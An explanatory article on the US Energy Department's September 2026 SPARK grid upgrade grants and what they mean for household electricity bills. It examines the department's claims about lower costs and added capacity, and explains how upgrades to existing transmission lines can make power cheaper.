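# What the Energy Department's September 2026 grid upgrade funding means for household electricity bills

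## What did the Energy Department fund, and what makes up a household electricity bill?

An American household's electricity bill pays for power plants to generate electricity, high-voltage transmission lines to carry it over long distances, and lower-voltage distribution lines to bring it from local substations to the house. On 24 September 2026, the US Department of Energy announced that it intended to put $1.9 billion into transmission through a grant program called SPARK (Speed to Power through Accelerated Reconductoring and other Key Advanced Transmission Technology Upgrades). The department said the projects would lower electricity costs for about 100 million Americans.

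### The announcement

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Speed to Power Investments Across 26 States* (2026) covers 31 projects with a combined cost of $5.25 billion. The federal government provides $1.9 billion, or 36 percent, and grant recipients must provide the other $3.35 billion, known as cost share. The average project costs around $169 million, of which the department provides around $61 million.

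Recipients plan to reconductor or rebuild more than 1,500 miles of transmission line. Reconductoring means replacing the wires on an existing line with ones that carry more power. Recipients also plan to install grid-enhancing technologies across nearly 21,000 miles. These are sensors, software and devices that let existing lines carry more power or steer it away from overloaded ones. A wire heats up and sags as it carries more current, so operators have traditionally given each line a fixed limit that assumes unfavorable weather. Dynamic line rating, a common grid-enhancing technology, bases the limit on the weather at the time, so the same wire can safely carry more on a cool, windy day. Most of the lines in the program will keep their existing wires, since these technologies cover about fourteen times as many miles as the new wires.

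The department expects the upgrades to add over 23 gigawatts of capacity. This is transfer capability, the most power that operators can safely move from one part of the grid to another at a given time, and power plants must still generate the electricity. *Energy Department will spend nearly $2 billion to squeeze more electricity* (PBS News, 2026), an Associated Press report, equates the figure to enough power for 16 million homes but wrongly describes the projects as producing that power. The added capacity is specific to each line, so extra room on a line in Ohio is of no direct use to a household in Alabama. The extra room is valuable where there is congestion, which means that a line is full and more expensive local plants must run even though cheaper power is available elsewhere.

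Two recipients seem to account for about a third of the national total. Ohio's utility commission estimates that its upgrades will add the equivalent of 5,820 megawatts (5.8 gigawatts). The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, expects about 1,900 megawatts from upgrading some 125 miles of line in Tennessee, Alabama and North Carolina. The one-third share assumes that the department counted both at those values.

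### Where the money comes from

SPARK's funding comes from the 2021 Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, in which Congress authorized up to $10.5 billion over five years for the Grid Resilience and Innovation Partnerships (GRIP). SPARK is the third round of GRIP under a new name. The first two rounds covered fiscal years 2022 to 2024, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces $1.9B Investment in Critical Grid Infrastructure*. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reports that about $7.4 billion in awards had been announced by late 2024. Latitude Media (2026), an energy news outlet, reports that the department obligated, or legally committed, $7.06 billion across 105 projects in 2023 and 2024. SPARK uses part of the remaining money.

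The funding's purpose has changed more than its source. The Biden administration's rounds leaned towards protecting the grid against extreme weather and connecting renewable power. SPARK is part of an initiative that the department launched in September 2025. The department's *Speed to Power* describes the initiative as a way to secure enough power to win the global race in artificial intelligence while meeting growing demand for affordable electricity. A former department official told Latitude Media that the new round appeared to be about rising demand from data centers.

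The department also told applicants that it did not want projects that prioritized connecting "intermittent" generation at odds with the administration's energy goals, which in practice means wind and solar. Nor did it want applications that would spend a significant part of their budget on customer rebates. SPARK does not offer households a credit or discount on their bills, so any saving has to reach them indirectly, through cheaper power or through spending that utilities no longer need to make.

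### The three funding tracks

SPARK has three tracks, each based on a different section of the 2021 law and with its own rules on who may apply. The amounts below come from the Department of Energy's *SPARK Informational Webinar* for applicants. The eligibility rules come from that webinar and from *DOE Releases $1.9 Billion Funding Opportunity for Grid Upgrades and Expansion* (McDonald, Hantson and colleagues, 2026), a summary by lawyers at Holland & Knight.

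| Track | Federal money | Awards the department foresaw | Who may apply | Minimum cost share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid Resilience | $427 million | 5 to 10, of $10–100 million each | Grid operators, owners of lines and power plants, distribution companies, fuel suppliers | 50% (25% for small utilities) |
| Smart Grid | $614 million | 25 to 40, of $10–50 million each | Companies, nonprofits, universities, tribes, state and local governments | 50% |
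| Grid Innovation | $862 million | 3 to 8, of $100–250 million each | States, tribes, local governments, utility commissions | 50% |

Grid Resilience pays for new wires and related equipment that make failures less likely or less damaging. The law reserves 30 percent of this track, about $128 million, for small utilities, those selling no more than 4 million megawatt-hours a year. Smart Grid pays for digital control of the network and covers reconductoring only where it supports that control. Grid Innovation, the largest track, favors big projects that cross jurisdictions, expand transfer capability between planning regions or help connect very large new customers. Private utilities cannot lead a Grid Innovation application, which helps explain why state governments are among the winners. McDonald and colleagues note that for-profit organizations can still take part as subrecipients.

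The department expected to make at least 33 awards across the tracks but chose 31 projects. Recipients as a group are paying 64 percent of total costs, while the rules required most applicants to pay at least half.

The department set applicants a goal of raising a line's power-carrying or transfer capability by at least 50 percent with physical upgrades, or its transfer capability by at least 25 percent with operational or digital upgrades. It also listed verified cost savings and a payback period of ten years or less as goals. The payback goal is encouraging for customers, but a project as a whole can recover its cost within a decade and still leave some households paying more, depending on who bears the cost and who gets the cheaper power.

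### Selection is not yet an award

The September announcement named projects that the department had selected. The department and each applicant then negotiate scope, budget and conditions, and the federal government is bound only once they sign an agreement. In the notice for a different grant program, the Department of Energy (2023) told applicants that selection for negotiations is "not a commitment to issue an award."

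SPARK opened on 12 March 2026, with full applications due on 20 May. The Department of Energy planned to announce its selections in August but did so in September. It expects to make the awards between October 2026 and January 2027, according to its program page. Projects then have about 48 months, so one that receives its award in January 2027 and uses the full term would finish around the start of 2031.

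Recipients have described the status of their funding differently. PPL Electric Utilities (2026), a Pennsylvania company, announced that the department had selected its Montour reconductoring project for a grant. Pattanaik (2026), in *US DoE selects Three Corners Connector for SPARK programme*, reported that the Three Corners Connector, another transmission project, had won the right "to enter negotiations for potential funding." The Ohio Governor's Office (2026), in *DeWine Announces $273 Million U.S. DOE Grant to Upgrade Ohio's Electric Grid*, referred to a grant already awarded. It said that $137 million of the $273 million would go to the state utility commission. Most likely, $273 million is the full cost of the work and $137 million is the federal share, since $137 million is almost exactly half the total and $273 million is above the $250 million ceiling that the department had foreseen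 for its largest awards.

On 13 October, three weeks after the funding announcement, the Department of Energy put TVA's SPARK project at $159.7 million in *Energy Department Backs Major Grid Expansion Across Eight States* (2026). The federal share works out to roughly $80 million, the 50 percent that the rules allow. The department added that final funding, scope and schedule still depended on signed agreements and on environmental, permitting, regulatory and tribal reviews. The October announcement also featured a separate TVA award under GRIP of about $581 million, including $250 million in federal money.

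Two other Department of Energy announcements that autumn are easy to confuse with SPARK funding. On 20 October the department offered about $967 million to states, territories and tribes under a separate formula program (*Energy Department Announces New Investments to Strengthen America's Power Grid*, 2026). In November it made a conditional commitment to lend up to $2.8 billion to the Wyoming Intertie, a project by the developer Grid United (*Energy Department Announces $2.8 Billion Loan to Strengthen Grid Reliability*, 2026). Neither announcement reported that any SPARK award had been signed or that any SPARK project had been changed or dropped.

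The selected projects may not all get their money. In October 2025 the department sent cancellation notices to recipients of more than $2 billion in earlier GRIP awards, almost all of them in states that had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024. Some recipients sued, and a judge ordered the department to reinstate the seven projects in the case. Latitude Media reported in spring 2026 that the department did not appear to have formally withdrawn any of the obligated money, but that funds were not flowing normally either. Former officials told the outlet that SPARK would test whether a department with far fewer staff could still pay out large grants. But the current administration chose the SPARK projects to fit its own priorities, so it should be less likely to cancel them for political reasons than the awards it inherited.

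### What a household pays for

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistical agency, calculates the average residential price by dividing what households pay for electricity by the kilowatt-hours they buy. A kilowatt-hour is the energy a 1,000-watt heater uses in an hour. The average includes fixed monthly charges, so it is usually somewhat higher than the rate per kilowatt-hour printed on a bill.

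U.S. households paid an average of about 16.5 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity in 2024, according to the EIA. The average household used roughly 860 kilowatt-hours a month and paid about $142. In 2025 the price rose to a little over 17 cents, which would bring the monthly bill to nearly $150 at the same level of use. Prices vary widely by state. Households in Hawaii pay more than 40 cents per kilowatt-hour, while those in Louisiana paid about 12 cents in 2024.

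The EIA has also estimated how the average price divides between generation, transmission and distribution. The shares change from year to year, mostly with the price of fuel, and the figures in the table are rounded.

| Part of the bill | What it pays for | Approximate share | On a $142 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | Power plants and their fuel | 55–60% | about $80 |
| Distribution | Local lines, substations, meters | about 30% | about $43 |
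| Transmission | High-voltage lines | 12–13% | about $18 |

These shares are based on the average price for all customers, including factories and offices. Distribution makes up a larger share of a household's bill than the table shows, because homes need the whole local network, while big factories often take power directly from higher-voltage lines. The table also doesn't list taxes and other charges separately. These may include state and local taxes and charges that fund energy-efficiency programs and help for low-income customers, and they vary so much from place to place that a national figure would be of little use to a household.

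The SPARK grants pay for transmission, which is the smallest of the three parts of a household bill. If transmission were free, the average household would save about $18 a month. The larger possible saving is in generation, because better lines can let cheap plants replace expensive ones. A transmission upgrade can therefore lower the generation part of a bill while raising the transmission part by whatever share of the cost customers have to cover.

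### Who sets each part

No single authority sets the price of electricity. A state utility commission sets the distribution charge for investor-owned utilities. It starts with the utility's rate base, which is the investment on which regulators allow a return. Customers repay that investment over the life of the equipment, and also pay the return and the utility's running costs. The commission divides the total among classes of customer, such as households, shops and factories. Many states now have large-load tariffs, which set special rates and contract terms for very large customers such as data centers.

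The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates the movement of power between states, oversees most transmission rates. Most of Texas has its own grid, and the state commission oversees transmission rates there. Where one company owns both the power plants and the lines, the state commission often includes transmission costs in a single retail rate, so they may never appear as a separate item on a household's bill.

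States differ most in how they regulate generation. In much of the Southeast and the West, a regulated utility owns power plants, transmission and distribution, and no other company may sell electricity to homes in its territory. The state commission sets a price that covers the utility's costs plus a return. Rates generally include a separate fuel adjustment, so when the utility spends less on fuel, the rate falls at the next revision.

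Texas, Pennsylvania, Ohio, Illinois and most of the Northeast have separated generating power from delivering it. The local utility still has a monopoly on the wires, and regulators still set its charges. Competing plants sell power into a wholesale market, and households can usually choose the company that buys it for them. Those that don't choose generally get a default supply, which the utility buys under state rules.

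Wholesale prices in these markets vary by location. When a transmission line is full, the price rises on the side where more expensive plants have to run. The market operator then collects more from buyers on that side than it owes to generators on the cheaper side, and the difference is called congestion rent. Some regions also run a capacity market, an auction that pays power plants to be available in future years. Suppliers pass this cost on to customers, so a higher auction price can raise a household's generation charge even if fuel costs don't rise.

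States don't divide neatly between the two systems. Many regulated utilities also trade in wholesale markets. West Virginia's, for example, belong to PJM, the market that also covers Pennsylvania and Ohio. City-owned utilities and customer-owned cooperatives, which together serve roughly a quarter of American customers, mostly set their own rates through a city council or an elected board.

SPARK's recipients operate under different arrangements. PPL Electric Utilities owns the wires and delivers power in a competitive state, so its Montour project would affect the delivery charges that regulators set. Any fall in the price of power would come through the wholesale market. TVA's own board sets its rates, and TVA sells most of its power to local utilities, which then set theirs, so it fits neither model. Savings from its 125 miles of upgraded line would have to pass through both sets of rates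 before reaching a home in Tennessee.

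## What does the claim about 100 million people mean, and what supports it?

In its September release, the Department of Energy said the 31 projects would receive $5.25 billion to improve reliability and "lower electricity costs for approximately 100 million Americans." Taken literally, the quoted phrase describes a purpose of the spending, though most readers would take it as a forecast that costs will fall.

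The Associated Press was more cautious. Levy and Daly (2026) reported in *Energy Department will spend $2 billion to squeeze more electricity* that the upgrades "could" lower costs for about 100 million people, and attributed the claim to officials. Daly (2026) also used "could" in an earlier version, *The Energy Department to spend nearly $2 billion to squeeze more power*, which was based on program details the news agency had obtained before the public release.

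Amir (2026) asked in the headline of a TechRadar article, *US government reveals $5.25 billion spending on boosting national grid*, how the money would affect energy bills. To answer that, a household would need to know how much it will save, when the saving will start and how the Department of Energy calculated it, but the department does not appear to have published any of this. In early December 2026, its program page still gave the figure of 100 million without a dollar amount, a date or a method.

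The Department of Energy also promised lower costs before it had selected any projects. When it opened the program on 12 March, three weeks before the first proposals were due, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that modernizing the grid would lower electricity costs for families and businesses. The department added the figure of 100 million people later, when it announced the selections.

### Who the 100 million might be

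A hundred million people is a little under a third of the US population, or about 40 million households. The figure could mean the number of people the funding recipients serve or the number whose bills will fall, which is a much stronger claim.

The number most likely comes from the applications. In its *Notice of Funding Opportunity Part 1*, which sets out the rules for SPARK, the Department of Energy asked applicants to describe their projects' expected outcomes, such as "number of customers impacted." Adding up those answers and converting customers into people would produce a figure like 100 million. But a project can affect customers by preventing blackouts, or by adding enough grid capacity for a new factory, without lowering their bills.

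The 100 million figure is also consistent with a count of people served. According to Levy and Daly, the biggest recipients were state agencies in Colorado, Indiana, Ohio and Oklahoma, which together received $810 million. About 29 million people live in those four states, and the Tennessee Valley Authority, another recipient, supplies power to roughly 10 million more. Counting everyone in those areas gives about 39 million people for five recipients, before adding the others.

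The count could also include everyone who buys from a wholesale market that a project might affect. The PJM market, which includes Pennsylvania, serves about 67 million people. A single upgraded line in Pennsylvania could in principle shift wholesale prices for many of them, but for most the change would be too small to notice. So the total could vary widely depending on how small an effect the department counted.

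Bills are unlikely to fall for everyone the recipients serve. When an upgrade relieves congestion, power usually gets cheaper in the area that was short of it. The price can rise a little in the area with the cheap plants, because those plants can now sell to more buyers. Some customers will also pay more towards the upgrade than they get back from it.

### Lower than what?

"Lower electricity costs" could mean that bills will be lower than they are today, or lower than they would have been without the upgrades. Suppose a household pays $150 a month, other costs would raise its bill to $160 by 2030, and a line upgrade saves it $2. Its 2030 bill would then be $158, which is $2 less than it would have been without the upgrade but $8 more than it is today.

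The funding notice supports the second meaning. The department asked reviewers to judge how much a project would "reduce or avoid" electricity system costs, and it listed avoided or deferred transmission lines among the benefits applicants could claim. An avoided cost is one that customers would otherwise have paid later, so avoiding it doesn't lower their current bills.

This is a reasonable way to measure an upgrade's value, since utilities have to compare it with what they would otherwise do. But it makes the claim hard for a household to check. Levy and Daly report that bills are rising faster than inflation in many parts of the country. Even if they keep rising, the department can say SPARK lowered costs, and a customer could test that only against an estimate of what the bill would have been without the program.

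### What applicants had to show

The department did ask applicants for evidence of savings in production or capital costs, alongside its goals for transfer capability and payback, but they did not have to meet every goal. According to the Department of Energy's notice, each project had to support "one or more" of four groups of benefits:

- capacity
- reliability
- affordability
- ease of copying the project elsewhere

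The cost savings and the payback period both belong to the affordability group, so a project could instead qualify through the capacity group, for example by making room for data centers. The notice also required all applicants to show how their projects would reduce the cost to consumers, but it didn't set a figure they had to reach.

The rules on affordability also varied by track. Smart Grid applicants had to show measurable savings for customers. Grid Resilience applicants had to document a contribution in at least one of three areas, only one of which mentioned lower costs for consumers. The other two were reliability and support for growing demand, which included cheaper connections for very large customers.

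Customer costs made up a small part of the score. Reviewers gave 40 percent of the marks for technical approach and impact, which the department divided into nine equally weighted items. One item was whether the project would reduce system costs and "result in lower costs for customers." It was worth about 4.4 points out of 100, the same as a clear description of the project. Affordability could also earn marks under near-term impact, where it was one of several examples. After scoring, the official making the selections could weigh other listed factors, such as geographic spread, American-made materials and the administration's priorities, but the list did not include lower bills.

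Even a project that met every goal would not necessarily lower bills:

- **Production cost savings.** Production cost is what it costs to run power plants, mostly fuel. When a cheap plant replaces an expensive one, some of the saving may go to the owner of the cheap plant, which can now sell more power.
- **Capital cost savings.** These arise when a utility upgrades an old line instead of building a more expensive new one. Customers avoid a larger increase, but they may still have to pay for the upgrade.
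- **Transfer capability.** Raising a line's limit from 1,000 to 1,500 megawatts meets the 50 percent target. If the line rarely carried more than 800 megawatts, there was little congestion to relieve and the extra room saves almost nothing. The next line along the route may also be full, in which case the extra power has nowhere to go.
- **Payback period.** A project that costs $100 million and saves $10 million a year pays for itself in ten years. The calculation adds up savings for everyone on the system, including businesses and power companies, so it cannot show what an individual household gains.

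The savings in an application are also forecasts, because the recipient hasn't done the work yet. For Grid Resilience projects, the department accepted engineering models and simulations as evidence of added transfer capability, and reports or studies as evidence of the expected benefit. Grid planners normally use these tools, but the results depend on assumptions about fuel prices, demand and which power plants will be running.

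The payback goal allows a rough estimate of the savings if the projects succeed. If all 31 projects recovered their combined cost of $5.25 billion in ten years, they would save $525 million a year. Divided among 100 million people, that is $5.25 each, or about $13 a year for an average household of two and a half people. Households buy a little under two-fifths of the country's electricity, so if the savings were shared in proportion to use, a household would get about $5 of the $13 and businesses the rest. A five-year payback would double these amounts.

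Actual savings could be larger or smaller, since the department has not published payback periods for the selected projects. The calculation also leaves out whatever households pay towards the recipients' $3.35 billion. Still, by this estimate, the program could meet its ten-year goal and save a household only about a dollar a month.

Better evidence may come later, because the department plans to collect data from SPARK projects and earlier grants to measure their benefits. It will also review each project periodically and can stop the funding if progress is too slow. Those reviews cover performance, schedule, milestones, reporting and the project's contribution to the program's goals, so a recipient could pass them before anyone has measured a change in bills.

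### The 23 gigawatts

The other prominent figure, 23 gigawatts for 16 million homes, equals about 1.4 kilowatts per home. Household consumption averages about 1.2 kilowatts across all hours, so the conversion would be reasonable for power plants that run most of the time.

It doesn't work for transmission lines, because added capacity lets them carry more power, but plants still have to generate that power. The department told Grid Resilience applicants not to include new power plants or storage, except where the equipment helped to control the line. Assistant Secretary Catherine Jereza, who heads the office that runs SPARK, used a more accurate term in the September release, "additional grid capacity."

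The 23-gigawatt total may also overstate how much more power the grid can carry at any one time. Applicants for Grid Resilience money had to report each project's transfer capability in megawatts before and after the upgrade, and the department probably reached its total by adding up figures like these. But if two lines run end to end on a single route and each gains 500 megawatts, they add 1,000 megawatts to the total while the route can carry only 500 more. The gain from dynamic line rating can also disappear on a hot, still afternoon, when air conditioning pushes up demand.

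The number of homes has no direct connection to the 100 million people either. Sixteen million homes hold about 40 million people. The homes figure converts capacity into household use, while the 100 million figure counts people who are supposed to benefit from lower costs.

23 gigawatts is a lot for the money compared with the previous round of the same program. In that round, in October 2024, the department chose 32 projects and expected them to add 7.5 gigawatts, according to S&P Global's *US DOE announces $2B for projects, expected to boost grid capacity* (2024). Utility Dive put the total public and private investment in that round at more than $4.2 billion.

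| | October 2024 round | SPARK, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal money | about $2 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Total investment | over $4.2 billion | $5.25 billion |
| Expected added capacity | 7.5 GW | over 23 GW |
| Work on lines | 300 miles of new line; new wires or grid-enhancing technologies on over 650 miles | New wires or rebuilding on over 1,500 miles; grid-enhancing technologies on nearly 21,000 miles |
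| Federal money per gigawatt | about $267 million | about $83 million |
| Total investment per gigawatt | about $560 million | about $228 million |

SPARK's expected capacity per federal dollar is about three times that of the 2024 round. Most of the difference probably comes from the kind of work funded. The 2024 round paid for new lines, which cost far more than sensors and software, and for projects whose main purpose was not to carry more power. For example, Entergy Texas was due to receive $53.8 million to strengthen about 950 structures on its local distribution network against extreme weather, and Arizona Public Service $70 million for wildfire protection and smart grid technology.

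The gap is smaller for a 2024 project that did aim to carry more power. According to S&P Global, TVA expected its $250 million grant that year to add as much as 2.4 gigawatts, or about $104 million of federal money per gigawatt, which is fairly close to SPARK's average of $83 million. SPARK therefore looks like a cheaper way to add transfer capability, but not three times cheaper for similar work. The capacity figures for both rounds are also expectations from when the projects were selected, not measurements of what finished projects have delivered.

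### A department claim that does include dollars

The department has estimated the savings in dollars for another set of transmission upgrades. In July 2026, it announced a loan to AEP Texas of up to $3.26 billion for about 100 transmission projects covering roughly 2,800 miles (*Energy Department Closes Loan to AEP Texas*, 2026). The department said the investment would save more than one million Texas households and businesses about $685 million over 30 years.

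Spread over 30 years and one million customers, $685 million comes to about $23 per customer per year, or $1.90 a month. Since the department said "more than" one million, $23 is the most the average customer could save. The average also includes businesses, which use more electricity than homes, so a typical household would probably save less. The average American household paid roughly $1,700 for electricity in 2024, and $23 is a little over 1 percent of that.

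The saving probably comes from cheaper borrowing. A federal loan usually carries a lower interest rate than a utility would pay elsewhere, and regulators let the utility pass its interest costs on to customers. The estimated saving is about 0.7 percent of the full loan amount a year, which is plausible for a difference in interest rates. If so, the department was comparing the federal loan with ordinary borrowing for the same projects. Customers would still have to pay for the lines, so their bills could rise, though by less than they would with ordinary borrowing.

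SPARK's savings could be larger or smaller than this. Recipients don't have to repay its grants, and its projects aim to relieve congestion as well as reduce what utilities spend. But $1.9 billion divided among 100 million people is only a one-time $19 each. The upgrades would have to make power noticeably cheaper to save people much more than that.

The Texas announcement shows that the department can publish an amount, a period and an approximate number of customers. A household could at least work out an average if the department published the same three figures for SPARK.

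### Wright's hope for the winter

Wright came closest to giving a date at the news conference for the grants, held at a PPL site in Allentown, Pennsylvania. According to Levy and Daly, he said work should begin right away and hoped some improvements would be in place before the coming winter, to limit price spikes when extreme weather pushes up demand.

That is possible for a small part of the program. Wright described a form of dynamic line rating that uses optical fibers already in transmission lines to measure temperature and wind. Where the fibers are in place, a utility might need only monitoring equipment, software and changes to its operating procedures. The department also favored projects that could start working quickly. New wires take longer because crews have to order materials and schedule safe times to switch off the line.

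Widespread gains before winter are unlikely because the Department of Energy may not make some awards until January 2027 and allowed about 48 months for each project. In early December, its program page listed no completed upgrades. A recipient could start earlier with its own money, but many households would still not see the benefit that winter because their rates change only when a regulator or supplier updates them.

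## How can upgrading existing lines make power cheaper?

An upgraded line makes power cheaper mainly by letting plants with low running costs replace plants with high ones. It can also let a utility put off building a new line, buy less emergency power or pay for fewer local power plants. The saving depends on how much more power the line can carry when it would otherwise be full.

### What limits a line

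The most common limit is heat. Operators cap a wire's temperature to prevent excessive sag and damage to the metal, as *Wind Variability and Its Effect on Transmission Line Capacity Estimation* (2025) explains. A wire reaches a steady temperature when it loses heat as fast as it gains it, and *Co-Optimization of Network Topology and Variable Impedance Devices under Dynamic Line Ratings* (2026) gives the largest safe current as:

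I = √((heat lost to the air + heat radiated − heat gained from the sun) ÷ resistance)

Wind increases the heat a line loses to the air, while hot weather reduces both that loss and the heat lost by radiation. The safe current rises with the square root of the net cooling, so doubling the cooling raises the current by only about 41 percent.

Long lines often reach a voltage or stability limit before they get too hot. *Leveraging Existing Infrastructure* (2021), from EPRI, a nonprofit that does research for the power industry, divides lines roughly by length. Heat limits short lines. On longer ones, the voltage at the far end drops too low first. On the longest, a small change in demand can make the voltage unstable. Installing wire that tolerates more heat adds little capacity to a line that has already reached its voltage or stability limit.

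A line's capacity also depends on the equipment at either end. If the wires can carry 900 megawatts but the transformer can handle only 650, the line can carry only 650. EPRI's survey of utilities found that substation equipment rather than the wire limits a significant percentage of circuits.

Operators must also keep the grid running if any one line or power plant fails. Suppose two identical lines run side by side and each can safely carry 600 megawatts. If together they carried 1,200 and one failed, the other would have to carry twice its safe limit. Operators therefore hold the total to about 600, or somewhat more if a line can briefly exceed its normal limit. Upgrading only one line to 900 megawatts would not help, because the upgraded line might be the one that fails.

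### Replacing the wires

Most conventional transmission wires have aluminum strands around a steel core and are limited to about 93°C. Advanced conductors can run continuously at 150 to 200°C, according to *Utility Perspectives on Making Grid-Enhancing Technologies Work* (Okullo, Caspary and colleagues, 2025), a report by a group of utilities and grid operators that use or plan to use the equipment. Some have a carbon-fiber core, which is lighter than steel and sags less when hot. Replacing a line's existing wires with advanced conductors typically raises its capacity by 25 to 100 percent, often on the same towers.

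The Department of Energy (2024) put the cost of adding capacity this way at roughly one-third that of building new lines. *Contingency-Aware Nodal Optimal Power Investments with High Temporal Resolution* (2025) puts it at about half, with construction taking 1.5 to 3 years, compared with 5 to 15 for a new line. Costs vary with the condition of the old towers and substations. The wire often accounts for less than 5 percent of a project's cost, so a better one adds little to the total.

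PPL's SPARK project is at the expensive end. The company told Levy and Daly it was receiving $71.5 million to modernize roughly 30 miles of line, or about $2.4 million a mile in federal money alone. Since PPL must at least match the grant, the full cost should be at least $143 million, or nearly $5 million a mile.

The gain also depends on the rest of the line. Okullo and colleagues report that American Electric Power, a large utility, raised the capacity of two 120-mile lines in Texas by 40 percent. *Unlocking Transmission Efficiency through Grid Enhancement Solutions* (Arent, Heath and Kaufman, 2026) cites the wire's manufacturer as saying that the company's Texas project nearly doubled capacity. If both figures describe the same lines, they may differ because the manufacturer counted the capacity of the new wire alone, while the utility counted the capacity of the whole line.

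Some advanced conductors fracture more easily than ordinary wire during installation, and standard X-ray inspection can miss the cracks. Crews also usually have to switch off a line to replace its wires, which can make congestion worse until they finish. The Texas crews avoided this by working on live lines.

### Adjusting the limit to the weather

Dynamic line rating increases the capacity of a line without replacing its wires. Sensors measure the weather or the wire's tension and sag, and software recalculates every few minutes how much power the line can safely carry. Okullo and colleagues estimate that this raises capacity by 10 to 40 percent in favorable weather. At the September news conference, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the method would let lines carry more "but safely and only in the right conditions."

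In *An Empirical Analysis of the Operational Efficiencies and Risks*, Engel, Marmillo and colleagues (2021) tested how often conditions are right. They monitored a line in Massachusetts for a year and compared three ways of setting its limit. The first, a static limit, assumed air at 100°F in summer and 50°F in winter, with a wind of about 2 miles per hour. The second adjusted only for air temperature, and the third was dynamic line rating. The researchers worked for National Grid, which owns the line, and LineVision, which makes the sensors.

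| | Summer | Winter |
|---|---|---|
| Static limit | 160 MVA | 199 MVA |
| Average limit adjusted for air temperature | 184 MVA | 204 MVA |
| Average dynamic limit | 214 MVA | 237 MVA |
| Share of time the dynamic limit was above the static one | 93% | 77% |

(An MVA, or megavolt-ampere, is close to a megawatt for most transmission lines.)

The average gain over the static limit was about 34 percent in summer and 19 percent in winter. But for 7 percent of the summer and 23 percent of the winter, the line could safely carry less than its static limit. Using sensors at those times makes the grid safer but can add to congestion.

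Much of the gain may also come without SPARK. In 2021, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered transmission companies to start adjusting their near-term limits for air temperature. On the Massachusetts line, dynamic rating raised the temperature-adjusted limit by only about 16 percent. Comparing sensor-based limits with the old static limit can therefore overstate what the sensors add.

Sensors may help least when demand is highest. Jones, Dvorkin and Craig (2026), in *Dynamic Line Ratings Counteract Transmission Investment Needs Driven by Climate Change*, note that hot weather raises demand, lowers line limits and tends to coincide with light winds. *Sensitivity Analysis of Dynamic Line Rating for ACSR Conductors using IEEE-738* (2026) cites research in which high temperatures pushed a line's capacity below its static limit. In Massachusetts, however, the wind was strongest around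 midday, close to the usual peak in demand, and the worst hours were often at night. To know which pattern applies to its line, a utility would need local measurements along the whole route, because the least-cooled stretch limits the rest.

### Steering power around a full line

Electricity spreads across every available path, and more flows along paths with less impedance, or opposition to alternating current. One line can therefore reach its limit while a parallel line still has spare capacity.

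Suppose two parallel lines can each carry 400 megawatts, but one has half the impedance of the other and so carries two-thirds of the power. When that line reaches 400 megawatts, the other is carrying only 200, and the pair can deliver no more than 600. A power flow control device can raise the impedance of the full line until the two share the power equally. The pair can then deliver 800 megawatts, provided the grid could keep working if one failed.

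These devices add little when the parallel lines are also full. When those lines have room, the devices can change which lines a utility has to expand. *Valuing Static Synchronous Series Compensators in the U.S. Grid* (2026) modeled a national expansion plan with and without one type of device. With it, the number of lines that needed more than 50 megawatts of extra capacity fell 19 percent, from 2,684 to 2,169. Spending would not necessarily fall by as much, because the plan had a fixed expansion budget and put more of it into the largest lines.

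Operators can also redirect power by opening or closing circuit breakers, which is called topology optimization. Switching off a line sometimes lets a network deliver more power. Suppose a weak line with a limit of 100 megawatts takes a quarter of the power on a route, and a stronger line with a limit of 500 megawatts takes the rest. The weak line reaches its limit when the route carries 400 megawatts. If operators switch it off, the stronger line can carry 500 megawatts on its own.

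Switching needs software but little or no new equipment. However, it leaves the network with one fewer path if something else breaks. Operators have to check each new layout before using it, and Okullo and colleagues report that planners worry about having too many possible layouts to study in advance.

### Typical gains, costs and installation times

In *Electricity 2026* (2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, compares the technologies. Its ranges are worldwide estimates. The last column combines the limits described above.

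| Upgrade | Capacity gain | Relative cost (1 = lowest, 5 = highest) | Time to put in place | How dependable the gain is | Where it adds little |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic line rating | 20–30% | 1 | 1–2 years | Low | Hot or still weather; lines that heat does not limit |
| Topology optimization | 5–15% | 1 | 1–2 years | Medium | Networks with few alternative paths |
| Power flow control | 10–20% | 2 | 2–3 years | Medium | Areas where parallel lines are also full |
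| Reconductoring | 50–100% | 3 | 3–4 years | High | Long lines; lines with undersized transformers |
| New high-voltage line | Varies | 5 | 7 years or more | High | Places where the developer cannot get land or permits |

Other sources give much shorter times. Latitude Media, reporting on an earlier Department of Energy study, said utilities could greatly expand dynamic line rating in under three months, for less than 5 percent of the cost of rebuilding a line. In a 2016 trial in Ireland, a crew installed and switched on a power flow device in five hours. The longer IEA times probably include planning, approval and changes to control-room systems. The IEA's range for reconductoring leaves little room for delay within SPARK's 48 months.

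Costs differ just as widely. According to Okullo and colleagues, PPL estimated that it could install dynamic line rating for less than $1 million, and it put the technology on three lines. That estimate is under 2 percent of the federal grant for PPL's 30 miles of reconductoring.

Based on the IEA's figures, reconductoring would normally meet SPARK's goal of a 50 percent gain from physical upgrades. Dynamic line rating could meet the 25 percent goal for digital upgrades, but power flow control and topology optimization would usually fall short on their own. A recipient cannot simply add the percentages, because several of the technologies relieve the same limit.

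### An example with two areas

Suppose area B needs 1,000 megawatts of power. Its own plants can produce a megawatt-hour for $60, while plants in area A can produce one for $30. The line from A to B can carry 600 megawatts, so B imports 600 and generates the other 400 itself. Each hour, B's power costs $18,000 for the imports and $24,000 for the local generation, or $42,000 in total.

An upgrade then raises the line's limit to 750 megawatts, so B imports 150 megawatts more and generates 150 less. Each megawatt-hour replaced by imports saves $30, so the total cost falls by $4,500 an hour, mostly in fuel.

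| Line limit | From A | From B's plants | Cost of supplying B, per hour | Saving, per hour | Market price in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 MW | 600 MW | 400 MW | $42,000 | – | $60 |
| 750 MW | 750 MW | 250 MW | $37,500 | $4,500 | $60 |
| 900 MW | 900 MW | 100 MW | $33,000 | $9,000 | $60 |
| 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW | 0 | $30,000 | $12,000 | $30 |

The price in B stays at $60 after the first upgrade because B still needs its own plants for the last 250 megawatts. In a wholesale market, the most expensive plant needed at a given time normally sets the price for everyone. Buyers in B still pay $60,000 an hour, and the $4,500 saving initially becomes extra congestion rent. B's price falls to $30, halving what buyers pay, only when the line can carry the full 1,000 megawatts.

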